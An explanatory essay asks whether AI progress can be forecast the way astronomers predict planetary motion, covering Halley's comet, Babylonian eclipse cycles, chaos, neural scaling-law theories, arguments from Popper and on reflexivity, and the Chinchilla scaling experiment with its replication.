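# Whether AI progress can be predicted as planetary motion is, and what forecasting it would require

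## What makes planetary motion predictable, and what AI progress is

AI forecasting means trying to predict when artificial intelligence systems will be able to do things they cannot do yet. The ability may be narrow, such as beating the world chess champion, or broad, such as doing most of the work people are paid for. Forecasters call the ability or event they are trying to date a milestone. Their predicted dates can differ widely. In a 2009 conversation, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a machine smart enough to improve itself within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable.

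Luke Muehlhauser started from that disagreement in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group he then directed that studies the long-term risks of AI. On whether experts could settle it, he noted that astronomers predict eclipses decades or even centuries ahead, but that technological development "tends to be messier than astronomy". He did not take the comparison further, but the astronomers' success has identifiable causes, and we can ask which of them also apply to AI progress.

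Celestial mechanics, the study of how bodies move under gravity, has four advantages. It has a law of motion, a rule that gives a system's next state from its present state and the influences on it. Astronomers can use telescopes to measure the initial conditions, which are the present positions and speeds from which a forecast starts. Few outside influences disturb the planets. And eclipses, oppositions and comets recur, so astronomers have been able to check their forecasts against observations for centuries.

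### The law and the starting point

Under Newton's law of gravitation every body pulls on every other, with a force that grows with their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. For a body *i* among several others, the acceleration is

**a**ᵢ = Σⱼ G mⱼ (**r**ⱼ − **r**ᵢ) / |**r**ⱼ − **r**ᵢ|³

where **r** stands for position, m for mass and G for a constant of nature, and the sum runs over all the other bodies. Anyone who knows where the Sun and planets are and how fast they move can work out every acceleration, advance all the positions by a short step of time, and repeat. The French astronomer Jacques Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, gives the size of the step for a conventional method: 40 days is short enough to follow Jupiter, but a calculation that includes Mercury needs steps of half a day. The procedure uses no record of what the planets did before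 the starting date.

The model of planetary motion also leaves out very little. Laskar counts planetary motion among the best modelled problems in physics. Astronomers can treat the planets as points (though the Earth and Moon need more care), add small corrections from general relativity, and ignore the mass that the Sun loses.

Johannes Kepler's third law, published in 1619, lets us calculate by hand how long a planet takes to orbit the Sun. NASA's *Orbits and Kepler's Laws* gives it as p² = a³, where p is the orbital period in years and a is half the long axis of the orbit in astronomical units (Earth's value is 1). For Mars, a is 1.524. Its cube is 3.540, and the square root of that is 1.88, so Mars should take 1.88 years, or about 687 days. NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet* lists 686.98 days.

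Kepler found this rule in observations and could not explain it. W. W. Norton's *Kepler's Laws Describe Planetary Motion*, a textbook chapter, classes all three of his laws as empirical because they predict how the planets move but include no theory of why. Newton's theory of gravity later supplied one. Having that theory makes little difference for Mars but a great deal for a body that the planets pull off course.

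### Clairaut's comet

If comets followed Kepler's laws alone, they would return at exactly equal intervals, the historian David Wootton points out in *Calculating the Return of Halley's Comet* in History Today. But Halley's comet takes anywhere from 74 to 79 years. Edmond Halley had good measurements of only three appearances when he announced in 1705 that the comet would return in 1758. He attributed the uneven intervals to the pull of Jupiter and the other planets, so he later changed his prediction to the end of 1758 or the start of 1759.

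A better prediction required calculating those pulls along the whole orbit. Alexis Clairaut did this with Nicole-Reine Lepaute and Joseph Lalande, and the effects of Jupiter and Saturn alone took them six months, according to *Clairaut, Alexis-Claude* (2007), in the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers. On 14 November 1758 Clairaut told the Paris Academy of Sciences that the comet would reach perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, in the middle of April 1759; the encyclopedia gives the date as 15 April. He warned that the small quantities he had neglected might make a month's difference, as the astronomer Charles Messier reports in *A Memoir, Containing the History of the Return of the Famous Comet* (1765).

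The comet passed perihelion on 13 March, 33 days from the date Clairaut had predicted. The error was a little over 0.1% of the comet's period of about 76 years, and almost exactly the margin he had allowed. He had published both the date and the margin before the event, so observations could have proved him wrong.

A forecaster can also use a miss of this kind to improve the calculation. For the following return, in 1835, Philippe de Pontécoulant predicted the perihelion to within two days. The improvement was not steady, and *Halley's Comet Over New Zealand In 1910* (2026) records that the comet reached perihelion in April 1910, a month earlier than predicted. But the winners of a German prize for the best forecast of that return later refined their calculation by including the pull of all the planets. Astronomers now also include forces other than gravity, chiefly the push of gas escaping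 from the comet as the Sun warms its ice. Because they had a law, they could trace the remaining error to influences they had left out.

### Prediction without a law

People predicted eclipses for many centuries before anyone had such a law. Babylonian astronomers used the Saros, a cycle of 223 lunar months (about 18 years and 11 days) after which eclipses repeat. *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy* (Brack-Bernsen and Steele, 2005) reconstructs their method. Possible eclipses are usually six months apart, and occasionally five. Thirty-three gaps of six months and five gaps of five months add up to 223 months, so each cycle has 38 dates on which an eclipse is possible, and the same list can be used for the next cycle. The Babylonians were using this method by about 575 BC, perhaps earlier.

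It worked well. *Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* (1996) checked 61 predictions of solar eclipses against modern calculation, and every one matched an eclipse visible somewhere on Earth, though often far from Babylon. The predicted times were typically off by just under two hours for solar eclipses and just over one hour for lunar ones. The study found no sign that the timing improved during the Late Babylonian period, the last seven centuries BC.

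Predicting eclipses with the Saros is extrapolation, which means extending a past pattern forward without deriving it from a cause. Extrapolation can be accurate for a very long time, as the Babylonians showed, but someone who knows only the pattern doesn't know why it should continue, and so can't tell when it will stop.

Jupiter and Saturn provide the clearest example. Over the centuries, observers had noticed Jupiter running ahead of its expected positions and Saturn falling behind. Halley added a steady acceleration to his tables, a term that grows with the square of the time, and astronomers relied on those tables for decades. Laplace later found the cause in Newton's law of gravity. Five times Saturn's yearly motion almost equals twice Jupiter's. In the values Laplace used, which Laskar reprints, the two products are 219,832.5 and 218,364 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of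 a degree). The difference of 1,468.5 arcseconds a year takes about 880 years to add up to a full circle. Over that time, the effect of each planet's pull on the other slowly builds up and then reverses.

So Halley had fitted a permanent trend to one stretch of a nine-century oscillation. Laplace's theory stayed within 2 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) of observations made between 1582 and 1786, while Halley's tables were sometimes off by more than 20. The theory also came within one arcminute of two positions recorded in the third century BC, far outside the period in which anyone had noticed the trend. A forecaster who extends a curve of AI progress faces the same problem as Halley. The curve may be a lasting regularity like the Saros, or it may be one stretch of a trend that will later bend, and the forecaster can't tell which from a good fit to past data.

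### Uncertainty that the equations leave

A law of motion does not make every question answerable. The inner Solar System (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars) is chaotic, which means that two almost identical starting states drift apart at an exponential rate. By Laskar's calculation an error in a planet's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years:

error after time t ≈ starting error × 10^(t / 10 million years)

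If astronomers misplace the Earth by 15 metres today, their forecast of its position will be wrong by 150 metres after 10 million years. After 100 million years it will be wrong by 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the forecast will be useless. Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only another 10 million years. *Surfing on the Edge* (2007) found a similar limit in separate simulations, where information about the inner planets' positions was lost within about 20 to 50 million years.

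Beyond that horizon astronomers can still give probabilities. Laskar and his colleague Mickaël Gastineau computed 2,501 futures of the Solar System over 5 billion years, each consistent with what astronomers know of its present state. In about 1% of them Mercury's orbit stretched drastically, in many cases far enough for the planet to hit Venus or the Sun. *Long-term instability of the inner Solar System* (2022) cites about the same figure from later work. Such a probability is only as accurate as the physical law used to compute it. General relativity turns Mercury's orbit by less than half an arcsecond a year, but when Laskar left it out of an earlier set of 1,000 simplified simulations, the orbit became extremely elongated in more than half of them.

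Over short spans the uncertainty comes mostly from the initial conditions, and the asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how it can change with new observations. A survey telescope in Chile detected the asteroid on 27 December 2024, and some of its possible orbits hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the estimated chance of impact was 2.3% before it rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% a day later, to 0.28% after observations from the following night, and to 0.004% within days. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that the European Space Agency's separate estimate peaked at 2.8% and had fallen to 0.001% by 25 February.

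Astronomers expected both the rise and the collapse. The asteroid's possible positions on the day form a long strip that includes the Earth, and the chance of a hit is roughly the share of the strip that the Earth covers. New observations shorten the strip, so that share rises as long as the Earth remains inside it. Once an observation moves the end of the strip past the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. The chance of a hit by Apophis, an asteroid discovered in 2004, also rose and then fell. According to Scientific American, it peaked at 2.7% before further observations brought it to zero.

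When the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025, it still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, the new observations reduced the uncertainty more than 30-fold and showed that the asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. Astronomers used the same law of gravity throughout and revised only their estimate of where the asteroid was. AI forecasters also revise their probabilities, sometimes by a lot, but they have no agreed set of possible courses for AI progress that a new observation could narrow down.

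### How developers train and test an AI model

Predicting AI progress as we predict planetary motion requires a quantity that corresponds to the planet's position. Current chatbots and coding assistants run on neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the network on text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

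Loss is the model's average prediction error on text, and training reduces it. For a single token, the usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The error is 0.69 when p is one half, 2.30 when p is one tenth, and zero when p is 1. After each batch of text, the training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it.

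Training or running a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. This number is called compute, and it grows with the size of the network and the amount of text it processes. Loss falls quite smoothly as compute grows, and researchers describe the relation with fitted formulas called scaling laws. These are closer to Kepler's third law, which Kepler fitted to observations, than to Newton's laws, which explain why Kepler's law holds.

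Training on text is only the first stage. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, and have it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that earn a reward, such as a program that passes its tests. They may also give it tools such as a web browser, or more compute for each answer. Two systems with the same loss on text can therefore differ widely in what they can do for a user.

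Researchers test and compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might be several hundred exam questions, or a collection of bugs in real software that the model has to fix. Once the best models all score near the top, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart, which they call saturation. Some researchers instead report a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which they expect the model to succeed half the time.

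An AI milestone is usually broader than a benchmark score and harder to define than an eclipse. "AI can do most office work" might be one. Before anyone can tell whether it has happened, someone has to specify which work counts, how well the AI must do it and who judges. These rules are called resolution criteria.

### What a useful measure would have to do

Few of the astronomers' advantages carry over to AI. Developers can measure loss, compute and benchmark scores precisely, but nobody has shown that these measurements are enough to determine the next state. AI progress is also subject to many outside influences. In 2013, Muehlhauser listed several, including an end to the steady fall in the price of computing, a growing reluctance to build machines more capable than people, and a "Sputnik moment" that would start a race between governments.

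He also thought that progress would depend on new mathematical ideas, whose timing is hard to predict. He gave the example of a lecture from the early 1920s in which the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly said that probably everyone present would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's Last Theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental. The transcendence proof came first, within a few years. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote in 2013. Forecasters also get little practice on the largest milestones, since the first machine to match human intelligence can arrive only once.

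The remaining method, extrapolation, needs a measure that meets two conditions. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon set them out in 2012, and Muehlhauser restated them in his 2013 essay. Progress on the measure has to be regular enough to extrapolate, and we have to know what level of the measure would imply that the milestone has arrived. The Saros cycle meets both conditions because it repeats and each marked place in it is the date of a possible eclipse. Muehlhauser knew of no measure that met both for human-level AI.

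Computer chess shows that one of the two conditions can hold without the other. By 1989 programs had been improving at a regular pace for two decades. At that year's World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would defeat the human world champion. One named the right year, 1997; 13 named earlier years, 28 named later ones, and one answered "never". Ray Kurzweil, who extended the trend, was almost exactly right. Playing strength was an ideal measure for that milestone, since a program that plays better than the champion can be expected to beat him. But the statistician I. J. Good had written in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. The trend was no help in predicting that milestone, since IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing except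 play chess.

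## Theories from which AI progress might be derived

Laplace could tell that the drift of Jupiter and Saturn would reverse because he had derived the drift from the law of gravity. A comparable theory of AI would let forecasters work out why a trend holds and what would end it.

One part of AI already has a law of motion, the rule by which training software adjusts a network's parameters:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (slope of the loss)

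Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Developers choose this rule and can read every parameter at any moment, so they know their initial conditions better than astronomers know the position of Mercury. But the rule acts on billions of parameters at once, and in general the only way to find out where a training run ends is to complete it. Theorists of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, are looking for a way to predict the result without completing the run.

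### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (posted in April 2026 and revised in November), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging. They propose calling it "learning mechanics" and expect it to calculate coarse averages such as the loss without following individual parameters, much as a physicist calculates the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. They base their case on five bodies of work.

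One approach is to solve simplified networks exactly. Without the nonlinear operations between layers, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of numbers. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked out how such networks change throughout training, assuming a suitable starting point and evenly spread inputs. The networks learn the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs first, then the weaker ones in turn. Similarly, ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

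Other theorists study networks with infinitely wide layers, where the mathematics is easier. They found two kinds of training, depending on how the network's output is scaled. In "lazy" training the parameters barely change and the network keeps the internal features it started with, while in "rich" training it develops new ones. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows the same split in a small network, with 200 hidden units, as it learns to copy one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its parameters turned towards those of the smaller network, but when they multiplied it by 30, the parameters hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

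A third group of theories describes simple regularities in measurements. One regularity concerns sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves around the current parameters. When every training step uses the whole dataset, sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays there. With a learning rate of 0.01, it settles near 200. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, and every step overshoots by more than the last. Training real networks doesn't diverge in this way because the overshooting moves the parameters towards flatter regions.

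The fourth body of work concerns hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at each size. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to rescale a network so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can now find the rate on a small model and use it on a large one.

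The last possible basis for a theory is evidence that very different systems end up alike. Given the same random noise, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures. If design matters so little, there may be a simple explanation. Claims that networks also share internal representations are less secure, because the results depend on how researchers measure similarity.

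Theorists have worked on deep learning for decades without producing a general theory. Simon and colleagues respond to the doubts this raises by arguing that large models have been available to measure for only a few years, that physicists and others have since joined the field, and that most major sciences also took decades to develop. Some sceptics say the solvable cases are far too simple to explain a chatbot. Simon and colleagues concede that a full account will take considerable time, but point out that partial theories such as the learning-rate rule are already useful. They tell those who want a theory of data instead that both are necessary.

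Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human scientists working with AI will make the breakthroughs. Their view is itself a forecast of AI progress, and nothing in learning mechanics supports it.

Critics of the paper mostly dispute how useful the theory will be. So far it has largely explained things that experimenters had already seen. The main exception is the learning-rate rule, which engineers could have found by trial and error or from a much simpler model. The theory's scope is a more serious problem for forecasting. The paper compares learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal circuits to biology, and the study of its abilities and personality to psychology. Milestones are about abilities, so predicting them from learning mechanics would be like deriving psychology from physics, which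 physicists cannot do.

### From the dimension of the data to an exponent

Loss is the quantity that such a theory could most plausibly predict. Experimenters find that it falls roughly as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss ∝ N^(−α)

The exponent α determines how much the loss falls as a model grows. For language models, one widely used measurement is 0.076, which means doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. With an exponent of 0.5, which researchers have measured for image classifiers, halving the loss would take only four times as many. Theorists of deep learning would like to derive α from a theory, as physicists can derive Kepler's third law from Newton's.

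Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived it from geometry:

1. An image may have thousands of pixels, but a network may need far fewer numbers to describe what matters for its task. Let d be how many it needs, the dimension of the data.
2. A model with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into about N cells and fit each one separately. If the cells have sides of length s, then N = s^(−d).
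3. Within each cell, a common type of network fits a flat surface to a curved one. The gap between them grows as s², and the loss depends on the square of the gap, so it grows as s⁴.
4. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d), and α is about 4/d.

In eight dimensions, for example, halving the side of each cell takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many parameters and cuts the loss by a factor of 16.

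To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks of many sizes to imitate randomly generated networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They measured α from the losses and, separately, estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' last hidden layer. The measured α agreed well with the value the formula gives for the estimated d. The formula also agreed well with the results for a standard set of small images.

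The formula did much worse on language. The observed exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the dimension measured in a small GPT-2 model was more than 90, which gives an exponent of at most 0.044. This result is still consistent with the theory, because 4/d is only a minimum, which α exceeds when the data have extra structure. But a forecaster who used 4/d as the exponent would have concluded that halving the loss takes about 6 million times as many parameters, whereas the observed exponent implies about 9,000 times as many. The method of estimating d is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the same idea to the amount of training data.

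### From skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose instead that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned each one or not. They also suppose that some quanta are useful in far more sentences than others, and that a model learns the most useful first.

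Suppose the k-th skill on the list is needed with a probability proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and that learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the skill applies. Once a model has learned the first n skills, its remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the total probability of the others, which scales as n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the avoidable loss falls as N^(−α).

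The same reasoning gives an exponent for data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, D training examples are enough for a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The avoidable loss therefore falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem to fit these assumptions, with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned each subtask abruptly once they had enough parameters or data, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, roughly as predicted. A smooth loss curve can therefore result from averaging over many sudden gains in ability.

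Real language models fit the theory less closely. In the Pythia family of open models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, so a single skill cannot account for the improvement. The measured exponent was 0.083, but that came from six models, and a seventh, larger one broke the trend. The researchers also tried to identify skills inside a language model and count how often each is needed to predict text. The frequencies roughly matched the exponent, though this finding is tentative.

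The theory also implies that the exponent for data is always smaller than the one for parameters, since α/(α+1) is less than α. But in almost all of the measurements that Sharma and Kaplan reviewed, the data exponent was slightly larger.

The two explanations may be compatible. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* uses percolation theory, the physics of how clusters form and connect, to argue that natural data can take the form of either one dominant low-dimensional shape or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law.

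### Predictions from the statistics of text

Neither theory starts from a property of text that is easy to measure. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) came closer in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, which analyses a toy model that predicts each token from only the one before it. They derived the model's loss from the network's width, the vocabulary size and the power law that word frequencies follow, and their curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

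In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) study models that can use longer contexts. They need two measurements. The first is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict given more of the preceding text. With n earlier tokens in view, the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. They find that it falls roughly as n^(−β) for tokens n apart.

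A model can learn only those links that stand out from chance in its training data. In a sample of P tokens, chance fluctuations have a size of about P^(−1/2). A link across n tokens stands out when n^(−β) is larger than that, so the longest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to exploit everything within that distance, its avoidable loss falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

The team measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These give a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94 give 0.141 ± 0.025. The team then trained models on different amounts of each text and fitted the exponent to successively longer stretches of the loss curve. The fitted exponent agreed with the prediction for all eight points on the Wikipedia text, and for up to 10 of the first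 12 on TinyStories.

This is the closest anyone has come to calculating an exponent before measuring it. Cagnetta and colleagues still had to train models to estimate γ, so the calculation was not entirely from text, though models of several different designs gave consistent values. The tests also reached usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at a time.

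*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) derives a different exponent, one-third, from softmax, the operation that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Language models use softmax to choose the next token and also in attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant parts of the context. To put nearly all the probability on one option, softmax needs very large scores. Let c be the typical size of the scores. As c grows, errors persist only where two options are almost tied, and the loss from these cases falls as 1/c. Training increases c at a rate set by the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/c². As a result, c grows as the cube root of time, and the loss falls as time^(−1/3).

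This result requires no power law in the data. Large models see most of their training text only once, so training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data. The exponent for data should therefore also be about 0.33. Analyses of the Chinchilla experiments, which DeepMind published in 2022, give 0.28 to 0.37. Liu and colleagues also found that the loss in two families of open models fell with an exponent close to one third, while the scores in some attention layers grew with the same exponent.

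The theories differ on whether the exponent depends on the text. Liu and colleagues object that their rivals' data analysis ignores irreducible loss, the part that remains however long training lasts because text is never fully predictable. Ignoring it can greatly change the fitted exponent. Suppose the true loss is 2 + 2D^(−1/3). When D grows a thousandfold from 1, the loss falls from 4 to 2.2, and someone who fits a power law without subtracting the floor of 2 gets an exponent of about 0.09 instead of 0.33. But Liu's theory covers training time and leaves out model size. Comparing the two texts can't settle the question, because the predicted values of 0.185 and 0.141 differ by only about one and a half times their combined uncertainty.

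A related hypothesis, from *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), is that the exponents are fixed and that changes of architecture or data alter only the coefficients. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that fitted exponents seem to depend mostly on the data, and that rigorous work on scaling does not yet cover transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the exponents can also change with how researchers prepare the data, and the power-law form itself may be an artefact of the fitting. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings.

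### One training run and a whole research field

If theorists established that the exponent for data is exactly one third, we would know that ten times as much data removes about 54% of the avoidable loss. To predict a date, a forecaster would still have to know whether developers will take two years or ten to collect that data and pay for the training. The forecaster also couldn't tell from the exponent what a model with the lower loss could do for its users.

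Each of these theories describes a training run whose architecture, data and learning rule are already fixed, but researchers keep changing all three. If only the coefficients can change, as *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes, better architectures and data will lower them, but the theory does not predict when those improvements will come. No known rule determines how the field as a whole progresses, as the learning rule determines how a network's parameters change. Some modellers write equations for how research speeds up further research, but they have to assume or fit the terms.

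This might only mean that nobody has found the right theory yet, but two older arguments about human affairs in general imply that nobody will.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, so he concluded that nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. The argument applies to AI progress because it depends heavily on new knowledge.

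The argument is sound for the content of discoveries. In 2010 nobody could have described the transformer in enough detail to forecast it without inventing it. But a forecast of the rate of progress does not have to describe any discovery. Someone can predict that in five years researchers will need only a tenth of today's compute for the same performance, without claiming to know how they will do it. Kurzweil predicted when a computer would beat the world chess champion without knowing how to build Deep Blue. Michaud's model illustrates why this can work. A theorist who cannot say which skill a network will learn next can still predict its loss, because the loss averages over so many skills. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

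Popper's argument still applies when progress depends on a few large ideas. An average rate of progress is steady only if many small discoveries contribute to it, none of them essential. If a milestone depends on a single missing idea, there is nothing to average, and forecasters can only guess, as Hilbert did about which theorem would be proved first. Even a steady rate may not last, since the ideas that sustained it may run out. Popper therefore gives us a reason not to expect a derivation of AI progress like Laplace's for Jupiter and Saturn, but we need data to determine whether the rate of progress is regular enough to extrapolate.

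### Forecasts that change what they predict

The second argument is reflexivity, meaning that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Astronomers' predictions don't affect how planets move, but people read forecasts of AI progress and act on them. A prediction that an AI milestone is near may attract investment and bring it closer, or it may alarm a government into restricting the work.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave the best reply to the objection that publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), they argued that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction. Suppose AI companies would spend $100 billion next year if nobody published a forecast, and every $10 billion in a published forecast attracts an extra $5 billion of spending. A published forecast of $100 billion would be wrong, because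 spending would rise to $150 billion. A forecast of $200 billion would be right, because it would attract an extra $100 billion. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one such self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome has upper and lower limits and changes smoothly with the forecast.

So reflexivity does not make accurate public forecasts impossible in principle, but forecasters would need to know how people will react to a forecast, and AI forecasters mostly lack that knowledge. Nobody has measured how much investment a forecast of AI progress attracts. Reactions may also change abruptly as the forecast changes. Suppose a project would succeed unless the government banned it, and the government would ban it only if official forecasters said it would succeed. Either a yes or a no from those forecasters would then be wrong.

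Forecasters can also make their predictions conditional, as astronomers do when people are able to intervene. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, so a warning that an asteroid will hit the Earth could prompt people to deflect it, which would make the warning false. Astronomers therefore calculate where the asteroid will go if nobody deflects it. AI forecasters can likewise say what they expect if spending on compute keeps growing at a stated rate. To give a date, they must also predict the spending, which a published forecast can change.

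## Experiments on how loss falls as models grow

Developers can predict a model's loss without knowing why loss falls. They can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they can't try different settings at full size. Instead, they run a scaling experiment, in which they train many small models, fit a curve to the losses, and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model. They then train that model to check the prediction.

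### DeepMind's Chinchilla experiment

In the best-known scaling experiment, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022) studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust it takes about four more operations. With compute fixed, doubling the number of parameters therefore halves the amount of text the model can be trained on.

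The team trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes with each. At every budget, a model of intermediate size had the lowest loss, because the smallest models could not learn enough from the text and the largest saw too little of it. The best size grew roughly as the square root of compute, so with ten times the compute, the best model has about three times the parameters and trains on about three times the text.

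The largest of the nine compute budgets was 3 × 10²¹ operations. DeepMind had already used about 190 times as much to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues extended their curves to Gopher's budget and estimated that the best model size was 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then used about as much compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a large test collection. Some of that advantage may be spurious, because Chinchilla's training data was over four times as large and so more likely to have included the test passages.

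Chinchilla overturned the advice from an earlier scaling experiment. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that ten times the compute called for 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text, and developers built ever larger models in response. Kaplan's curve fit his own runs well but became inaccurate when developers extended it beyond them. Many of those runs used models with fewer than 100 million parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the disagreement to this small scale, combined with Kaplan's decision not to count embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a larger share of a small model.

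### The formula and a worked example

To predict the loss itself, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the final losses of their runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. A and B set how large these terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

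The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size they give

- size term: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.084
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the size term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.2, and the data term by a factor of 10^0.28, or 1.9. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. This larger run takes 100 times the compute and removes half of the avoidable loss. Since the loss for one token is −ln p, the typical probability that the model gives the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

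### The replication

Two years later Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that the published constants do not fit the runs they came from. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They read each model's size and compute from its dot's position, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's colour. Then they fitted the same formula to the recovered results.

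They traced the poor fit to two mistakes. DeepMind's fitting software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, so it stopped before it reached the best constants. A lead author of the original paper confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

Stopping early also made the results look much too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues had put the exponent that relates the best model size to compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require around 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

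| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

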